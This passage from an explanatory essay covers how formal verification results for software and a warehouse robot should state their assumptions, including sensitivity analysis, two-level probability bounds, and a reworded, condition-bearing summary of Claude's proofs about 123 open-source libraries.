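Further work can remove some of the conditions. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more widely used.

Testing can also support a formal model that proofs rely on. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes another part of Anthropic's project, an interpreter for a subset of Python with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. Its results matched those of CPython, the standard interpreter, on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Because the interpreter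 is proved to follow the formal description, comparing it with CPython also tests that description, at least for programs like the random ones.

### Stating the conditions

Li and colleagues end their survey by asking authors who report a guarantee to specify which starting states it covers, what it requires of sensors and perception, what it assumes about any neural network, and where its probabilities come from. The perception requirement could be a maximum delay or a minimum rate of detecting people. The assumptions about a network could cover its calibration error or the conditions it can operate in. Li and colleagues also ask for a short sensitivity analysis showing how far each assumption can weaken before the guarantee fails.

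For the warehouse robot, the earlier calculation provides one. The robot and the person together cover 3.2 of the available 3.5 metres. If only one of the following values changes, the guarantee still holds with a walking speed of up to 1.75 m/s, braking as weak as 1.8 m/s², or a delay before braking of up to 0.28 seconds instead of 0.2. At 20 images a second, the flag can therefore go up one image late, but not two. Engineers know what to measure and no longer have to assume that the flag is always on time.

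For probabilities, Li and colleagues recommend a statement with two levels:

Pr over data collection [ Pr over runs [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the tolerated failure rate during operation, and δ is the chance that an unlucky data sample made the system look better than it is. The robot's 30,000 encounters without a miss give an α of one in 10,000 with a δ of 5%. To reduce δ to 0.1%, the engineers would need about 69,000 encounters without a miss. Like a wrong specification, an unlucky sample affects every robot at once, because they all use the same network. A strict risk budget would list δ separately, and at 5% it would exceed all the other entries. That entry would greatly overstate the danger, because it counts an unlucky sample as certain harm, when the miss rate would probably be somewhat above one in 10,000.

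A report should also distinguish finding bugs from proving that none remain. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software toolkit into formal languages and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this good news, but say that such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct.

News coverage of the library proofs shows how quickly conditions disappear. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reported them under a headline that ended "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries". A version with its conditions could read:

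Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about 239 test programs built from 123 open-source libraries, after patching bugs in some of them. The proofs show that each program ends normally, without a memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor, and accurate models of that processor and of Linux. They don't cover functions or call sequences that the test programs don't use.

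A developer can tell from this version that the proofs don't cover software that runs on an x86 server, or software that reads a stream in two pieces where the test program reads it in one.
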